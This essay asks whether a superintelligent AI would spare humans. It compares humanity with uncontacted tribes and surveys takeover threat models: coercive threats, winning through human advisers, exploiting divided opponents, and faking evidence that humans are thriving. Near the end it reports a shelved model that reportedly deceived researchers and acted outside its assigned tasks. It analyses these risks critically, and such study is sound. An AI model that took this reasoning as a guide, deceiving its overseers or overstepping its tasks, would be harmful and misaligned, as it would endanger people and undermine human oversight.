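In late 2026, AI systems still depend on people to run most of the physical industry that keeps them going. They are much further ahead in intellectual work than in running mines. John Clark Levin, a writer on AI, reports that the strongest models of 2026 are often very good at judging whether a paper's mathematics suits the problem it is meant to solve. This is expert work that earlier models did badly. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, November 2026) names two things that don't exist yet and would end the dependence: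 AI that can do all the work humans do, and robots that can handle the whole supply chain for computing.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of her post, and more likely than not within ten. She has since debated the timing with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Her forecast relies on companies automating their factories within a couple of years of AI being able to run them. She also expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the remaining humans are replaceable. An AI could also misjudge whether it still needs humans, which gives it a reason to be careful with us for a while.

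### Weak AIs and rival AIs

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 percent. He worries more about AIs that are not secure than about an indifferent AI taking humans apart for their resources, because a secure AI would gain so little by doing that.

An AI with only a modest lead might threaten to kill large numbers of people unless governments back down, and then have to carry out the threat. It might also be unable to make sure humans are harmless without killing them. Ryan Greenblatt agrees in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that weaker AIs would be more likely to kill many people, because they would find it harder to win any other way. Even after a successful takeover, humans would still pose a slight threat to an AI without total dominance. Failed attempts could also kill many people. But Greenblatt notes that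 an AI without full control may want human allies and so avoid killing people.

Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is war between powerful AIs. Taking a few extra days to keep the Earth habitable would barely matter to an AI society as a whole, but it could be disastrous for one AI racing another. Suppose two AIs each double their industry every ten days, a very fast rate invented for illustration. A two-day head start would give one of them 15 percent more industry than its rival. Either might make the Earth uninhabitable to gain that advantage, much as India's rivalry with China has made a port on Great Nicobar more attractive.

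Soares doesn't expect AIs to fight over resources for long. He suspects that he and Christiano disagree because they differ on how hard it is for one AI to gain a decisive advantage, which would end such conflicts early. If he is right that it's fairly easy, the danger to humans from war among AIs would soon pass. Human safety may therefore depend more on the gap between the leading AI and the next one than on the gap between AI and humans, since even an AI a million times more capable than humans could be threatened by an equal.

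In a 2026 response to Greenblatt, Levin describes another way a fight could start. Suppose an AI has no wish to kill anyone, but its industry begins to make the planet uninhabitable. People who could see that the oceans were about to boil away would fight back, and the AI would then have a threat to remove. He thinks either people would beat the AI early or it would exterminate them. Something similar happened in Tasmania, where colonists took the hunting grounds and then feared the people they had taken them from. But Levin's scenario works only if people can still fight effectively when they notice what is happening. If Shulman's police were already in place, an uprising might be no more dangerous to the AI than a prison riot is to a modern state, and the AI could put it down without killing everyone.

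### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

An AI might not need a large lead to take over. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, used three historical conquests to argue this in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and brought down an empire of several million people in two years. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, though some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

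Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with somewhat better technology and strategy can occasionally conquer a region with thousands of times its resources. It can do so even if it knows little about the region beforehand and its members fight each other. He suggests that an AI might likewise win through diplomacy. The conflict could be between humans with AI advisers and humans without them, rather than between humans and robots. The side with advisers could win, and we could find afterwards that the advisers were in charge.

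Historians object to the idea that a few hundred Spaniards conquered Mexico on their own. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without Indigenous allies, above all the people of Tlaxcala. The Tlaxcalans had resisted the Aztecs for decades, and fought the Spaniards too before joining them. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food, and a safe place to retreat to. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies at the final assault on the Aztec capital, making the Spaniards around 1 percent of his army.

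This supports Kokotajlo's point about diplomacy but weakens the claim that a small advantage was enough, because Cortés also needed a divided enemy. Carballo explains that Mexican empires usually dominated and taxed other cities without governing them directly, so the Tlaxcaltecs had no reason to expect the direct rule that Spain imposed. The Tlaxcaltecs did keep some autonomy for the rest of the century. People who sided with an AI against their enemies could similarly misjudge what it would do afterwards.

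Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, argued that disease was the main cause of the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed their emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Barnett pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Africans already had some immunity to Old World diseases. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* also describes smallpox as contributing to the collapse of Aztec resistance.

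Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't help Afonso, and that Cortés had already taken the Aztec emperor hostage and found allies before smallpox struck. Even if an epidemic killed 90 percent of the defenders, he argued, a force that had been outnumbered 10,000 to one would still face odds of 1,000 to one. Barnett thought this missed how epidemics destroy a society, because if nine people in ten die, the chain of command breaks down and the survivors may be too sick or frightened to organise. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew it after reading three long history books, and said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

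Barnett seems right that we can't separate the effects of the Spaniards' skill from those of the epidemics in Mexico and Peru. Afonso's case is the least confounded, but he took ports rather than whole empires. The three cases make it plausible that a small lead could be enough to take over a divided or disrupted world, which is a weaker claim than Kokotajlo's but still alarming.

The conquistadors were in constant danger. The Aztecs besieged Cortés's men in the imperial palace, and the Spanish suffered heavy losses when they escaped at night. In Peru, Manco Inca's rebels wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Invaders in that position had to assess everyone they met as a possible enemy or ally, and an AI with a similar technological lead would have to do the same.

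### Bargaining when either side could win

Goldstein applies bargaining theory to roughly this stage, when AI systems have about as much power as humans. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of what the two sides are fighting over. If the AIs think they have a 70 percent chance of winning, they expect to get 56 percent of the original total by fighting (0.7 × 0.8). If humans think their own chance is 60 percent, they expect to get 48 percent. These shares add up to 104 percent, so no division can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

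Such overconfidence is quite likely. There would be no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from, and biological weapons might be useless against software. People who think of AI as a docile tool may also assume they can't lose, and Goldstein notes that a bargaining model is hard to apply to someone who believes that.

AI is also likely to keep getting stronger, so humans would be losing relative power and would have a motive to attack preventively. An AI that expected such an attack might strike first. Some obvious compromises would change the balance of power, since accepting an off switch would weaken the AI and letting it improve itself would strengthen it. Neither side could easily trust the other to have limited aims.

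Once a war had started, it might be hard to limit. Human armies sometimes spare civilians or stop at a border because each side expects the other to do the same. Such limits may be harder to apply in a war with AIs, which may have no civilians and whose data centres may stand inside human cities. In a game that Goldstein uses, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, holding back is worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back too. Humans might not be that confident about an opponent whose thinking nobody understands.

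Goldstein's remedies include capping the growth of AI capabilities, measuring them better, and perhaps giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would also give AIs some basic private-law rights, including the right to make contracts and hold property, so that both sides would gain more from trading than fighting. They accept that this wouldn't prevent every catastrophic conflict. They also set aside the most capable AIs, which might neither need anything from us "nor face any risk from attempting to disempower or destroy us".

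Other recent models treat trust as the main problem. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), humans choose between trusting an AI and attacking it first, while the AI chooses between cooperating and fighting. If the AI does at least as well by confronting humans as by staying peaceful, the model has no stable peace. An AI that expects an imminent attack has more reason to confront humans, so their fear of war can help cause one. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses Totschnig's 2025 argument that humanity should surrender in advance, provided the AI is likely enough to have cooperative motives, and objects that a game with one turn each is too simple for this situation. Surrender also seems reckless while nobody can check an AI's motives, and the Moriori elders' decision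 not to fight shows how badly it can go.

None of this theory applies to an AI that is very far ahead, as Goldstein says. One reader of his online summary compared such an AI to a hurricane or an incoming asteroid, and thought working out how ants might negotiate with humans was a small part of the ants' survival problem.

### What humans lose by becoming harmless

Mohseni's paper models the move from an AI that needs humans to one that doesn't. It assumes that humans have two kinds of leverage, the AI's dependence on them and the damage they could do if bargaining failed, and that both shrink as AI improves. Once the AI is fully independent and doesn't care about humans at all, a deal that both sides accept can leave humans better off than before AI only if

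**γ > 1/s**

Here *γ* (gamma) is the damage humans could do, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources, and *s* is how many times more productive AI has made resources in human hands. If *s* is 10, humans could live as well as before on a tenth of the resources, but to secure that tenth they would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's potential output. The same amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction as that potential output grows. The ability to destroy 10 units would give humans enough leverage if the AI could produce 50, but not if it could produce 1,000.

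In this model, becoming harmless is bad for humans even if no war follows, because they lose the power to insist on good terms. A peaceful agreement may leave them poorer than they were before AI existed. This result depends on Mohseni's assumption that human leverage shrinks. If new kinds of work for humans kept appearing, for example, the AI might continue to depend on them. Mohseni also cites a 2024 argument by Barnett for the opposite view, that an AI which no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them.

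## Superintelligent AI: would it leave humans alone if it did not fear them?

If Barnett is right, a superintelligence that doesn't need people also has nothing to fear from them. In the removal test, *pL* is then zero, and the result depends mainly on how much the AI wants what people have (*R*) and how much it wants people to survive (*V*). But an AI could also kill everyone as a side effect of its industrial activity, without weighing *R* against *V*.

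### How an indifferent AI could kill everyone

Soares's main argument in *But why would the AI kill us* is that an AI can usually do more of whatever it is trying to do if it has more energy, and plants, animals and people contain energy. He recalls from an old calculation that burning a square metre of living things yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to the same area in a day. The Sun has vastly more energy, but the AI could use both sources. It would spare the biosphere only if collecting that energy took more resources than the energy was worth.

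The AI might also take the Earth's sunlight by building a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. A complete one would leave the Earth dark and frozen. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, argue on their book's website in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* that leaving a gap for the Earth would be possible but awkward. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so the gap would have to keep shifting through the swarm, and the collectors' waste heat could overheat the planet unless the AI directed it elsewhere.

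Christiano thinks fast industrial growth on the Earth itself is a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere, and some rough arithmetic supports him. People use about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times that from the Sun. If an AI's industry started at our present energy use and doubled it every year, it would match the absorbed sunlight within 13 years. Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. A planet that has to shed twice as much heat gets hotter by the fourth root of two, on the scale that starts at absolute zero:

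**288 K × 2^(1/4) ≈ 342 K**

The average surface temperature would rise from about 15 °C to 69 °C. This estimate ignores changes in cloud, ice and water vapour, and the AI might move its industry into space first. But it could kill everyone this way without taking any notice of them.

Something similar has happened before. In a 2023 essay in Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe how plants spread rapidly in the Late Devonian and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. They meant the essay to reassure readers, because AI still depended on people.

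### Seventy-seven dollars' worth of sunlight

A common reply, which Gans also made, is that the Earth is a tiny part of what is available, so an AI could easily do without it. Yudkowsky worked out the price in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The Earth has a radius *r* of about 6,400 kilometres and is about 150 million kilometres (*d*) from the Sun, so it intercepts this share of the Sun's light:

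**πr² ÷ 4πd² = (r ÷ 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰**

That is 4.5 parts in ten billion. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and the same share of his fortune is $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. He could easily send it, so whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

Readers objected that Arnault does give money away, around $100 million by one estimate. An earlier version of the argument used Bill Gates and included a reply to this objection, that Gates gives for his own purposes, which don't include you. Another reader pointed out that Arnault couldn't send everyone $77 because it would cost over $600 billion, more than three times what he has, whereas an AI would need to spare only one Earth. A third imagined an AI replying that all its own earlier versions would want a planet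 too.

The analogy is weakest where it treats humanity as one of billions of possible good causes. Arnault can fail to send someone $77 without having heard of them, but an AI that encloses the Sun has to deal with Earth, even if only by letting it freeze. Yudkowsky's narrower point still holds, because a completely indifferent AI has no reason to give up even a little sunlight for humans.

He adds that an AI that did care about humans wouldn't need a large Solar System to keep them alive. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies run on 800 billion watts, or less than a twentieth of a cent on Arnault's scale, though growing their food would take much more. Keeping people alive could therefore take far less energy than keeping the Earth in sunlight, and an AI that cared only about people's survival might not preserve the sunlight.

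### What a slight preference would buy

Christiano starts from the same small numbers but is much more hopeful. He guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a faint preference for keeping them alive would be enough for it to spare them. People spend larger shares of their resources on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI's preferences will probably be messy too, and Christiano sees many ways it might come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. He could accept an estimate as low as 50 percent for the chance that it will care, but not 10 percent.

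In terms of the removal test, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how likely *V* is to be zero. Soares thinks making a very capable AI care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it fully. He thinks an AI might well care about something *like* humans, but it might then build an improved version and discard the originals. Similarly, people who set out to preserve wild nature might redesign it so that animals no longer suffered.

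An AI that cared slightly about humans might still not care enough to spare them. Suppose, with an invented number, that an AI could eventually reach ten billion galaxies, and that sparing Earth meant giving up a billionth of them, which is ten galaxies. An AI that gives each of its concerns a small share of its resources, as people tend to, could easily give up that much. But an AI that always puts its resources toward whatever it values most would spare Earth only if it preferred one inhabited Earth to ten galaxies full of its favourite thing, and few people would call that a slight preference. One of Yudkowsky's readers made a similar point in terms of money, writing that an AI might be willing to pay a dollar for your survival, but once it is taking the Earth apart, your air and food cost more than a dollar.

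Today's AI systems learn largely from human writing, which might pass on some human kindness. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares the likely result to how people would treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they probably wouldn't let die out if saving it was safe and took almost no resources. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that without techniques nobody has invented yet, a superintelligence would be indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies, even though humans and current language models mostly aren't. The good behaviour of current models seems to be some evidence that a superintelligence would care slightly about humans, but it is weak evidence because none of these models has ever been able to do without us.

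### Greenblatt's numbers

Greenblatt gives figures for most of this in his notes for Redwood Research, which he calls low-effort and very speculative. The figures all assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The delay would reduce the resources they eventually control by well under a billionth.

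He guesses that there is an 85 percent chance of at least small motives to spare people. These could come from the AI's own preferences or from someone else who is willing to pay for human survival. He also sees a chance of about 20 percent that small motives wouldn't be enough, for any of these reasons:

- The AI is impatient, so that a month's delay costs it more than a millionth of what it values. (An AI like that would also gain less from a takeover and be readier to make deals.)
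- Several AIs are racing each other and can't agree to slow down.
- The AI never gets round to it. People and organisations are bad at carrying out very small, cheap priorities that have nothing to do with their main work, and an AI might be too.

Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 percent chance that small motives exist and are enough. Greenblatt is then slightly more optimistic, because the AI might care a lot (a 30 percent chance, he thinks) or might not want to expand fast. Industrial expansion is only one of the three ways he thinks people could die.

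| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| An AI that wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself, if expansion hasn't already caused extinction | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The extinction figures add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to about 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the expected share of people killed is

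**0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51**

or about half.

Greenblatt's optimism comes mostly from his 85 percent estimate that the AI would care at least slightly about people. One commenter followed the same reasoning but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. With Greenblatt's other assumption unchanged, the chance that small motives save people from industrial expansion falls from about 70 percent to between 8 and 12 percent. The commenter put the chance that an AI would learn to care during training at 1 percent, because if training had worked that well, there probably wouldn't have been a takeover.

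This is a good argument against expecting an AI to care deeply about humans, but a weaker one against expecting it to care slightly. Humans care slightly about gorillas and have taken much of their forest anyway. Greenblatt's 85 percent is still a guess that nobody can check. He doesn't think the exact figures should change what anyone does about AI, and that seems right, since even by his estimate, half of humanity would die.

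### Selfish reasons to keep people

An AI that didn't care about people might still have reason to keep them alive. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which needs zinc that humans own. If people can punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If they can't punish theft but can move to a rival AI's territory, it steals less so that they stay. If they have nowhere to go, a patient AI still leaves them something, as a sensible dictator does, because ruined people would produce nothing for it to take the next year. Even an AI with no long-term stake in people may have to pay in advance, since it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, and people could refuse to produce more than they need to live on.

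People do worse in each successive case, but they avoid catastrophe. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

This holds only if the AI gets more from people than it could produce by using their land and sunlight itself. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and the AI takes 40. If it could produce only 30 in their place, it does better to leave them there, but if it could produce 10,000, leaving them there means giving up 9,960 a year. The more capable the AI is relative to people, the less reason their output gives it to spare them.

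Yudkowsky makes the same objection to the idea that humans could trade for their sunlight. In his textbook-style example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Trade cuts the work from 26 hours to 25 in the more productive country and from 50 to 45 in the other. But the example assumes that both countries go on existing. Many horses could still have done useful work after cars arrived, but feeding them sometimes cost more than their work was worth.

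Another selfish reason for an AI to spare us is that somebody might be watching. According to *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, an AI can't rule out meeting alien civilisations, or being in a simulation that tests its behaviour. If it has killed its creators, others may treat it as a menace, and it can't undo the killing. Keeping us alive would reduce that risk and use few of its resources. Fear of a powerful rival, which endangered a harmless people on Great Nicobar, would protect humans here.

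The strength of this motive depends on how the AI makes decisions. An AI that considers only what its actions cause would spare people only if it expected to benefit as a result. One that expects similar AIs elsewhere to reason as it does has a stronger motive, because its decision to spare its creators may also determine how those AIs behave. But the aliens might care very little about us, and the AI could kill everyone and fake evidence that we were thriving. The essay concedes that "preserved" humans might live at bare subsistence with no say in anything.

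### Alive, but no longer in charge

Greenblatt notes that an AI with a very slight motive to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and put everyone in a shelter. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take even fewer resources, perhaps a trillionth of what the AI has. He counts this as death if the person wouldn't accept it on reflection. Keeping the Earth as it is would take the most resources, though probably still under a billionth.

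Greenblatt's death toll doesn't measure the loss of control that people would suffer even on an intact Earth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate kind of catastrophe from extinction or the collapse of civilisation. People might be healthy and rich, but humanity would no longer have meaningful influence over its long-term future or any realistic way to regain it. Letting AI make decisions doesn't count as permanent disempowerment as long as people can take the decisions back.

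*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) includes a "zookeeper" future, borrowed from Tegmark, in which only "some of us are kept alive and, to an extent, cared for".

Shulman and Soares disagree about how much the loss of control matters. Shulman thinks most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the distant galaxies, so telling them that everyone will almost certainly die would be misleading if survival on a small share of resources is likelier. Soares suspects that people who say they mainly want pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones would change their minds if they thought about it more. Shulman is probably right about most people. But people kept alive by an AI could not stop it from changing its mind, so their survival would never be secure.

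### What decent treatment would require

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) asks what it would mean to treat agents with different values well. Clippy is a nickname for the imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian could be just as deadly, since human bodies are an inefficient use of atoms if the aim is to produce as much pleasure as possible. The universalist aliens in Baum and colleagues' scenarios would attack the Earth for much the same reason.

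Carlsmith uses "niceness" to mean giving other agents' preferences some weight in their own right. If they don't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, even if they are useless and can't fight back. A nice agent doesn't have to adopt their goals, but it helps them on their own terms when it can do so easily, and it doesn't enslave them. Such an AI wouldn't put people in a shelter just because that kept them alive with the fewest resources, since it would also consider that most of them would rather keep the oceans.

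Carlsmith separates decent treatment from control of the future by imagining a group of kind, law-abiding humans who love paperclips and spend their spare money filling their garages with them. Most people would say that was their own business. But the group is also cleverer and harder-working than everyone else, and over the decades it becomes the most powerful on Earth without cheating anyone. Everyone else keeps their rights and a very large area of their own, but the group turns most of the universe into paperclips.

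In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith calls this a catastrophic waste, but says it is quite different from a group killing its neighbours and taking their property. The distant galaxies were never ours in any meaningful sense, so people could lose control of the future without being wronged. A takeover in Greenblatt's sense would be worse, because the AIs would seize power instead of earning it through deals they keep.

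Carlsmith admits that it is hard to say where one agent's territory ends. A commenter on the essay thought that liberal societies already respect boundaries too much, citing people who block new housing because it would shade their homes. A Dyson sphere, a structure built around the sun to collect its energy, would block sunlight for everyone on Earth. An AI that wanted to build one might see our claim to sunlight as we see a neighbour's objection to a block of flats.

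Decent behaviour also has to survive competition. Byrnes, commenting on the essay, thinks it is possible to build a powerful AI that respects norms for their own sake. But he expects an AI that cares only about results to achieve more of its goals, other things being equal, because it can break norms whenever it won't be caught. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a related problem in a changing population of AI systems, where human control can establish alignment but the alignment gradually wears away if well-behaved AIs stop gaining from how humans treat them. So even if an AI spares people at first, its successors might not.

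Carlsmith thinks humans and AIs should be nice to each other. If AIs with moral standing live peacefully alongside us, he thinks they should have some influence over the world's future, even if they want different things from us. His argument is mostly ethical, unlike Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI and philosophy, replied that humanity should keep its options open, because people can hand over part of the universe later if they decide that is right, but may not be able to get it back.

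## What the cases share, and where the comparison with AI fails

Wei Dai's advice assumes humans will still have something to hand over. Most peoples in the historical cases had no such choice, because a stronger society arrived. The table compares eight encounters. Its entries for the gap and for value are rough judgements, since nobody has measured either.

| Case | Capability gap | Danger from the weaker side | Value of what it held | Restraints on the stronger side | Outcome |
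|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinelese and India, since the 1990s | Very wide | None to the state, deadly to visitors | Low | A ban on landing, patrols, memory of earlier deaths | Left alone |
| Shompen and India, 2020s | Very wide | None | High (a port site) | A reserve whose borders the state can move | Clearing under way, effects unknown |
| Mashco Piro and loggers, since 2002 | Wide | None to Peru, some to loggers | High (timber) | A reserve covering a third of their territory | Logging and violent clashes |
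| The Tanaru man's people and ranchers, from the 1970s | Wide | Little, except to land claims | High (pasture) | Almost none | Probably massacred |
| The Tanaru man and Brazil, 2006–2022 | Very wide | None | High (the same land) | A government agency that guarded him | Left alone until he died |
| Hitnü and a friendly rancher, 1960s | Wide | None that he feared | Nothing he wanted | His own goodwill | A third died of measles |
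| Aboriginal Tasmanians and colonists, 1803–1847 | Wide overall, narrow in the bush | None to Britain, real for settlers | High (grazing land) | Orders that nobody enforced | Most died, survivors exiled |
| Moriori and invaders, 1835 | Modest | Little, because they refused to kill | High (land, food, labour) | None that worked | Killed or enslaved |

The danger these peoples posed hardly varies between the cases. None of them could have threatened a large state, although the Aboriginal Tasmanians frightened a colony and the Moriori might have driven out their invaders if they had been willing to fight. Differences this small can't explain why the outcomes range from peace to near-destruction.

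The capability gap doesn't explain much either. The Shompen face the same state as the Sentinelese, across about the same gap, yet bulldozers are at work on their island. A defender of the capability-gap argument could fairly point out that both of the peoples left alone faced states enormously far ahead of them, and a rich state may find it easier to leave land unused.

The value and restraint columns match the outcomes better. The weaker people suffered wherever they held something valuable and little restrained the stronger side. The Tanaru man also lived on valuable land, but an agency protected it. Greed doesn't explain the Hitnü case, since the rancher who brought them together wanted nothing from them.

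Eight cases are too few to prove this pattern. Even with only two possible values in each of the four middle columns, there would be 16 combinations, and eight cases could cover at most half. People also write about these cases partly because they are dramatic and well documented. The 196 uncontacted groups in the 2025 survey are only those that still exist. The value column also depends somewhat on the outcome, since people call North Sentinel's land worthless partly because nobody has tried to use it.

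The Moriori case alone shows that being harmless doesn't guarantee safety. But we can't infer from the table how often harmless peoples suffer, let alone how often they would if the stronger side were an AI.

### When an analogy is any good

*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) explains two conditions that the philosopher Paul Bartha has proposed for a good argument from analogy. First, the similarities must be clearly connected, in the familiar case, to the feature we want to infer in the new one. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that breaks it.

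Counting the likenesses between two cases is a poor way to judge whether a conclusion about one applies to the other. "Same colour as" and "same length as" obey the same logical rules, but the way swans of the same colour flock is no reason to think that lines of the same length gather in groups. A likeness can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, which might suggest that something lives on Mars, since Mars is freezing too. But cold makes life harder, so early Mars, which was warmer and less like Antarctica, was probably the better candidate.

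The usual reassurance about AI, that a superintelligence far ahead of humans would leave them alone as India leaves the Sentinelese alone, fails Bartha's first condition. India is far ahead of the Sentinelese, but that isn't why it leaves them alone, or it would leave the Shompen alone too. The technological gap may be more like the Antarctic cold, since it makes harm easier for the stronger side.

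Yuli_Ban's version is better. India places some value on the Sentinelese surviving and gives up little by staying away, so an AI that valued humans and gave up little by sparing them might do the same. That inference is plausible, but whether an AI would value humans remains in doubt. A warning based on Tasmania or the Chathams also rests on a plausible inference, that an actor who wants what a weaker people has and faces little restraint will take it. Applying that warning to AI requires showing that an AI would want something humans have and that little would restrain it.

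Whether an analogy is good enough also depends on how strong a conclusion it is meant to support. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis. One later philosopher found this fairly reasonable because Reid claimed so little, while John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. Both judgments apply to the tribe analogy. It shows that a powerful AI might spare or destroy a harmless humanity, but it is far too weak to show which the AI would do.

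In a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran notes that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people tend to use them on subjects they don't yet understand well, as is the case with superintelligence. Each difference between a tribe facing outsiders and humanity facing superintelligent AI therefore needs to be checked separately, because some suggest a greater threat from AI and others a smaller one.

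### A gap in thinking itself

An Indian official and a Sentinelese hunter belong to the same species. If they had been swapped at birth, each could have lived the other's life. The official can guess that a mother on the beach is afraid for her child, and this shared nature probably explains much of why officials value the islanders' survival. It also helps the weaker side resist, as Aboriginal Tasmanians did when they learned to fight men armed with muskets.

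A superintelligence would be ahead of humans in thinking itself, and might have options that nobody could foresee. The computer scientist Conitzer tries to convey this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* with imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, the humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on enormous farms, release them beside the ants' nests and spear them, and some ants get eaten in the process. The ants could not have predicted the farms or understood them if someone had tried to explain them afterwards.

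In other memoirs, the humans mean well but the ants still die. When a fungus spreads through the colonies, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, so they can turn an infected ant away from the nest but can't develop a medicine. When the humans have more freedom, they end up with a council debating whether ants would want to travel at close to the speed of light.

Conitzer assumes throughout that the humans do what they were set up to do, so the chapter isn't about a hostile AI. But it does make *V* look more complicated. An AI could greatly value human survival and still protect something that humans wouldn't recognise as the life they wanted. Tribes have had a milder version of this problem with missionaries and officials, but the Juma could at least understand what an airstrip was and object to it.

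So this difference mostly makes humans worse off than tribes. But being human also gave the colonists many of their reasons to do harm. They wanted pasture, women, servants and converts. An AI might want none of these, although it would want energy. The gap between humans and AI may also be smaller than the one between humans and ants, so that people could follow an AI's reasoning with enough time and help. Conitzer considers this possible but doubts that anyone can be confident of it, since people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its discovery.

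### Defenders inside the stronger society

Uncontacted peoples have allies within the societies that could destroy them. Indian law protects the Sentinelese, Indigenous federations have gone to court on behalf of the Mashco Piro, and neighbours such as the Yine and the Guajajara feed isolated groups or keep loggers away from them.

It isn't clear who would do this for humans after an AI takeover. Human campaigners would belong to the weaker group, and human courts couldn't enforce anything. Protection would have to come from the AIs, either because some of them cared about humans or because several had agreed on rules that happened to cover humans too. A second AI could act like the Yine, but it could also act like Britain, which annexed the Chathams and left the Moriori in slavery.

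This weakens the reassuring analogy, because it removes much of what protects the Sentinelese in practice. Before any takeover, however, humans are in a much stronger position than any tribe. They are still the stronger society and can pass laws about which AI systems anyone may build, whereas the Sentinelese had no vote on the regulation that protects them.

### Who made whom

The Sentinelese had no part in creating the Indian state or raising its officials. AI developers choose what a system learns from, reward some of its behaviour and discourage the rest, and can test it before anyone else uses it. They can therefore try to build in the concern for humans labelled *V* in the removal test, which is probably the best reason to expect humans to fare better than tribes.

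OpenAI does this partly through its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. On 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised the framework around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained that more capable models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. It is exploring ways to train models to understand why the principles matter.

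It makes sense to want an AI to be both faithful and caring. Governor Arthur seems to have cared about the Aboriginal Tasmanians, yet he exiled them against their wishes for what he believed was their own good. An AI that was faithful but didn't care would be only as kind as whoever gave it orders.

But writing down values is much easier than instilling them. A month before the revision, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and did things outside its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The model was supposed to be a major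 improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

These tests came before the October revision, so they can't show whether the new version of the Model Spec works. They do show that a leading developer can try to make a model honest and obedient and fail. The episode is also mildly encouraging because the company noticed the problem and withheld the model, whereas no tribe has ever been able to inspect a colonial power and have it changed.

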